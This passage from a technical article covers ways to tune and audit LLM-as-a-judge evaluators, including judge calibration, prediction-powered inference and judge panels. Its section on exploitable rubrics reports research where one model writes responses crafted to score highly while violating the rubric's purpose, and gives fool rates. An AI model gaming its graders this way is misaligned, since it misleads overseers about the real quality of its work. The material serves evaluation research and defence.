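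A search that limits the shift measured on test pairs tends to pick settings whose shift those pairs happened to underestimate, so the final check should use new pairs.

### Consistent scores from an exploitable rubric

A chatbot trained or selected on a rubric's scores may raise them in more elaborate ways than padding its answers or adding markdown. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics for this weakness. In one example, a rubric asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer, and a judge using it may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the policy allows 30 days.

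In their test, one model reads a criterion and writes a response meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. A judge scores the response. A third model, given neither the attack strategy nor the score, classifies each high-scoring response as genuine or an exploit. The "verified fool rate" is the share of attempts that score highly and are classified as exploits.

Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from six methods on four sets of response pairs. Rubrics from AgentEval had the highest agreement between judges, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58, but rubrics from Auto-Rubric were the hardest to exploit, with a fool rate of 30%. Agreement between judges can't reveal an exploit that fools all of them, and agreement between a tuned evaluator and its target judge likewise can't reveal one that fools both.

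They then had a model propose edits to the criteria, such as a cap on the score or a clause about what not to reward. The search accepted an edit only if it lowered the fool rate on development data without reducing agreement between judges by more than a set amount. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519. More than a third of the attacks still worked. Unlike reweighting, this method also requires new grading calls for each edit to a criterion.

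### Human labels for choosing between close settings

Many settings agree with the judge almost equally well, and a team can use a human anchor set to choose between them. The search first shortlists the settings whose agreement with the judge is within the margin of error of the best. The team then picks the one that agrees best with the human labels.

The shortlist should contain a few clearly different weightings. Suppose two weightings produce scores that correlate at 0.96 with each other and at about 0.6 with 100 human ratings. The difference between their correlations with the ratings has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap below 0.04 may be chance. If hundreds of near-identical weightings were compared, chance would mostly determine which one came out best. The final check needs labels that were not used to choose from the shortlist.

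This method can't help if every setting on the shortlist has the same bias. In the two-criterion example, the quality weights agree with the judge less than the tuned weights do, so on a large tuning set they wouldn't make the shortlist.

### Correcting the judge before tuning

Human labels can also be used to correct the judge's scores, and the evaluator can then be tuned to the corrected scores. Most correction methods use the labelled outputs to fit a function that converts judge scores to human scores.

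Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared two such conversions. One is a Bayesian linear model,

$$y = \alpha + \beta j + \text{noise},$$

where $j$ is the judge's score and $y$ the score to recover. Its priors centre $\alpha$ on 0 and $\beta$ on 1. The other is a neural ODE, in which a small neural network moves each score along a continuous path, so the conversion can be curved.

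Morandi tried to recover GPT-4's ratings of answers in the UltraFeedback dataset. The biased judge was a formula that lowered, compressed and bent those ratings, added noise, and gave some verbose answers an extra 0.35 points. The experiment involved neither human ratings nor a real biased judge. Morandi ran it with 100 labels and with 1,500, and tested both on 200 held-out answers.

| Correction | Labelled answers | Error in the average | Mean absolute error | Pearson's correlation | Difference in distribution (KL divergence) |
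|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.035 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.041 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Neural | 100 | 0.076 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Neural | 1,500 | 0.039 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

Morandi recommends the linear model for 50 to 100 labels and the neural one from about 1,000, but the evidence that the better choice depends on the number of labels is weak. With 100 labels the neural method already had the lower absolute error, and the linear model was clearly better only on the shape of the distribution, in a single random draw. Over 50 repetitions with 100 labels, the linear model's KL divergence averaged 0.060, about the same as the neural method's in its only run. The repetitions also confirm that the linear model barely improves with more labels, since its absolute error was 0.387 with 100 and 0.384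 with 1,500. The linear model is still the sensible default when labels are few, because it has only three parameters to fit.

A linear correction may need fewer than 100 labels, but Mukherjee and colleagues found rescaling unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated items. Showing the judge the same items as worked examples in its prompt did better.

Neither of Morandi's methods can remove the bonus for verbose answers, because neither uses answer length. They also don't change the ranking, because a linear conversion with a positive slope preserves order, and so does a neural ODE on a single score, apart from small numerical noise, since its paths can't cross. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) found the same with human ratings as the target. Of 17 correction methods, 14 significantly reduced the judge's error, but the median Kendall's tau with human ratings stayed at 0.450.

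A linear correction multiplies all the least-squares weights by $\beta$, so their proportions stay the same. It fixes severity and pass marks, but the tuned rubric still inherits the full length bias.

To remove that bias, the correction has to include length as an input:

$$\hat{y} = \alpha + \beta J + \gamma L.$$

In the two-criterion example, if human ratings measure quality exactly, regression gives $\beta = 0.80$ and $\gamma = -0.37$. Tuning to the corrected scores puts 22% of the weight on thoroughness, compared with 41% before the correction and 20% under the quality weights. With 100 labelled outputs, the standard error of $\gamma$ would be about 0.05, and noisy human ratings would increase it. The method corrects only for features that the team measures. If the human raters also overrate long answers, the corrected scores will keep that bias.

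Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, correct a judge's scores with regression models trained on both its written explanation and its score, which allows the correction to reorder outputs. On four datasets, the corrected judges consistently beat the originals on the measures they were trained to optimise, and they were competitive with fine-tuning. The corrected judges predict human scores better, but a bias can grow at the same time, as Soumik's results for Claude illustrate.

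### Correcting an average with prediction-powered inference

Often a team needs only a trustworthy average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are acceptable. Prediction-powered inference takes the evaluator's average over all outputs and subtracts its average error on the outputs that people have labelled:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - h_i).$$

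The first sum covers all $N$ outputs, and the second covers the $n$ outputs with human scores $h_i$.

For example, suppose an evaluator passes 82% of 5,000 answers, and people have labelled a random sample of 100 similar answers. The evaluator passes 80 of those 100 and people pass 71, so it overestimates the pass rate by 9 points. Subtracting this from 82% gives a corrected pass rate of 73%. If the evaluator and people disagree on 13 of the 100 answers, the corrected rate has a standard error of 3.5 points. The human labels alone would give 71%, with a standard error of 4.5 points. Adding the 5,000 automatic scores reduces the standard error about as much as 65 more human labels would.

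*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) multiplies the evaluator's scores in both sums by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. A poor evaluator gets a low $\lambda$, so its scores have little effect on the estimate.

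Divekar applied this to product search, measuring the share of relevant items among the top four results. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human-labelled queries reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. Human labels alone would reach 3.50 with about 48 queries, so the $946 spent on the judge saved labelling about 18 queries by hand. Nearly the same saving could have cost less, because 3,000 judged queries gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000.

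Divekar also reports a lower measured bias for the corrected estimates (0.70) than for human labels alone (1.04), but the difference is probably noise. *PRECISE* (2026), the longer paper on the method, drew 50 random sets of labelled queries for its sampling distributions. With 50 sets, the measured bias of the human-only estimate has a standard error of about 0.6. The estimates from LLM judgements alone, however, were significantly biased.

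In a production test, the method ranked three versions of a search system with 100 human labels and 8,400 LLM judgements. The uncorrected LLM estimates couldn't separate the three versions. A live experiment confirmed the method's order, and the winning version raised daily sales by 4.07%. The result is encouraging, but a random ranking of three systems would be right one time in six.

Prediction-powered inference corrects averages but leaves individual scores unchanged. It doesn't identify which answers the evaluator wrongly passed, so it doesn't help a team filter outputs or choose the best of four responses. The labelled outputs must resemble the rest and must not come from the tuning set, where the evaluator's errors may be unusually small.

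Each system in a comparison also needs its own human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that applying the same correction to every system can reverse a comparison. Suppose an evaluator passes 80% of system A's outputs and 75% of system B's, but these rates are 10 points too high for A and 2 points too high for B. Correcting each separately gives 70% for A and 73% for B, so B is better. Subtracting the average error of 6 points from both gives 74% and 69%, which makes A appear better.

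### Panels of judges

Tuning to the average of several judges cancels preferences that point in different directions. Across the five judges that Soumik tested, the average bias score for length is 0.18, because some preferred longer answers and others slightly preferred shorter ones. The average for markdown is 0.53, because all five were biased in the same direction. The average of these judges would therefore be a tuning target with little length bias but a strong markdown bias.

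Averaging also has a limited effect on random errors when they are correlated across judges. If the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$, averaging $m$ judges multiplies the error variance by $\rho + (1-\rho)/m$. With $\rho = 0.5$, averaging five judges reduces the variance to 60% of a single judge's, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 50%.

*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. If two of three judges are nearly identical, a plain average gives that pair two-thirds of the vote, and reducing their weight would bring their share closer to half. But two judges may also agree because both are accurate, and it is hard to tell these cases apart without human labels.

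A small number of human labels can improve accuracy more than a larger panel of models. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models checked whether feedback was valid. The models recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but were much worse at catching invalid feedback. With the best rule for combining their votes, the largest error in estimating a model's quality was 2.8%. A regression that used five human-labelled sets to correct each checker's bias reduced the largest error to 1.2%.

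Learning to combine judges helps less than one might expect. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten LLM judges, each with its own rubric for a quality such as truthfulness or clarity, which amounts to a rubric evaluator with ten criteria. The target was scores from an LLM playing 14 personas, such as a student or a chief executive, so despite the title, the results concern agreement with a model rather than with humans.

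| Way of combining the scores | Variance explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain average of ten | 0.498 |
| Linear regression baseline | 0.544 |
| Generalised additive model (a sum of fitted curves) | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

The linear baseline fits only a slope and an intercept to a score such as the plain average, so more than half of the gain over the average came from putting it on the right scale. When the target was GPT-4's own ratings, $R^2$ rose to 0.625, probably because one model is more consistent than 14 personas.

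When Sprejer and colleagues deliberately shifted or compressed the judges' scores, the plain average lost up to 40% of its $R^2$, while the learned combinations stayed fairly stable. When they distorted the target instead, random noise did little damage, but a systematic shift or a compressed scale in half of the personas reduced $R^2$ to below 0.40. Fitting can compensate for distorted criterion scores, but it reproduces distortions in the target. The fitted model also gave harmlessness very little influence, so a team that cares about safety should set a minimum weight or a veto for that criterion.

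Learned juries don't always transfer to new datasets. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) compared a learned jury with a fixed one on summaries from datasets left out of training, using human ratings as the target. On DialSummEval, the learned jury's Kendall's tau was 0.70 and the fixed jury's was 0.64. On SummEval, the learned jury scored 0.63 and the fixed one 0.68. The best single judge scored 0.69 on DialSummEval and 0.68 on SummEval, so neither jury improved much on it.

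Testing a rubric with several judge models may be more valuable than averaging their scores, because a rubric that works with several is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Roy and colleagues learned criteria from response pairs, then kept those on which the preferred response usually scored higher. This removes criteria such as brevity, which can separate many pairs but favour the preferred response only about half the time. Selecting criteria this way raised the accuracy of predicted preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over three judge models and two prompt templates. Auto-Rubric's criteria averaged 68.7%, though Roy and colleagues' criteria did better with two of the three judges. Most of the preferences came from people, but those in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4.

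It helps to keep one judge out of the search. A rubric that gains agreement with its target judge but loses agreement with the held-out one has probably picked up a bias peculiar to the target. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar check on AI agents that build benchmarks. The agent tried to make tasks that two models would fail, and the researchers then ran other models whose results the agent never saw.

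### From the data split to the final report

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes guidance on auditing LLM judges that Google published in October 2026. Google advises teams to score the same outputs repeatedly to check that the judge is stable, and to compare its scores with those of human experts using a statistic that corrects for chance. It also recommends using separate evaluators for separate criteria and running at least two different models. This is a reasonable minimum for a target judge. Google also suggests that consensus between models can reveal declining quality without immediate human review, but consensus will not reveal a bias that the models share. The procedure below therefore adds paired tests and keeps some human labels for the end.

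1. Write down what the scores are for, the agreement statistic, any pass mark, and the exact version, prompt and scale of the target judge.

2. Count the human labels. With about 200 or more, tune to people instead, as Cao and colleagues' results suggest. With fewer, tune to the judge and use the labels for checks.

3. Divide the prompts into a tuning set and a held-out set, or plan nested cross-validation if outputs are scarce. Split the human-labelled outputs in half, one half for choosing settings and one for the final check. Both halves should be random samples of the outputs that the evaluator will score in use.

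4. Audit the judge. Score about 100 outputs twice, compare the scores with the first half of the human labels, and run paired tests for length and format. If the judge hardly correlates with people, replace it or collect enough labels to tune to people.

5. If a measurable feature sways the judge and at least 100 labels are available for this step, correct the judge's scores with that feature as an input. With fewer, leave the scores alone and rely on limits in the search.

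6. Grade the tuning set and the edited copies on every criterion, preferably with a model from a different family than the judge's.

7. Record the results for equal weights and for regression. Search over weights on stored scores, and use Bayesian optimisation only for settings that need new model calls.

8. Reject settings that break the limits on the paired tests. If every setting with useful agreement breaks them, rewrite the criteria that respond to the edits, or tune to people.

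9. Make a shortlist of a few different settings with similar agreement, and choose among them with the first half of the human labels. Then fit the score conversion or the cut-off on the tuning set.

10. Run the chosen evaluator once on the held-out set, the second half of the human labels and a new set of edited pairs. If it agrees with people no better than equal weights do, use equal weights.

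11. Report agreement with the judge and agreement with people as separate figures, each with an interval and the result for equal weights. Include the shift on each paired test for the judge and the evaluator, the number of trials, the number of human labels, and the judge's version. If the report gives an average score for a system, correct it with that system's own labels from the second half.
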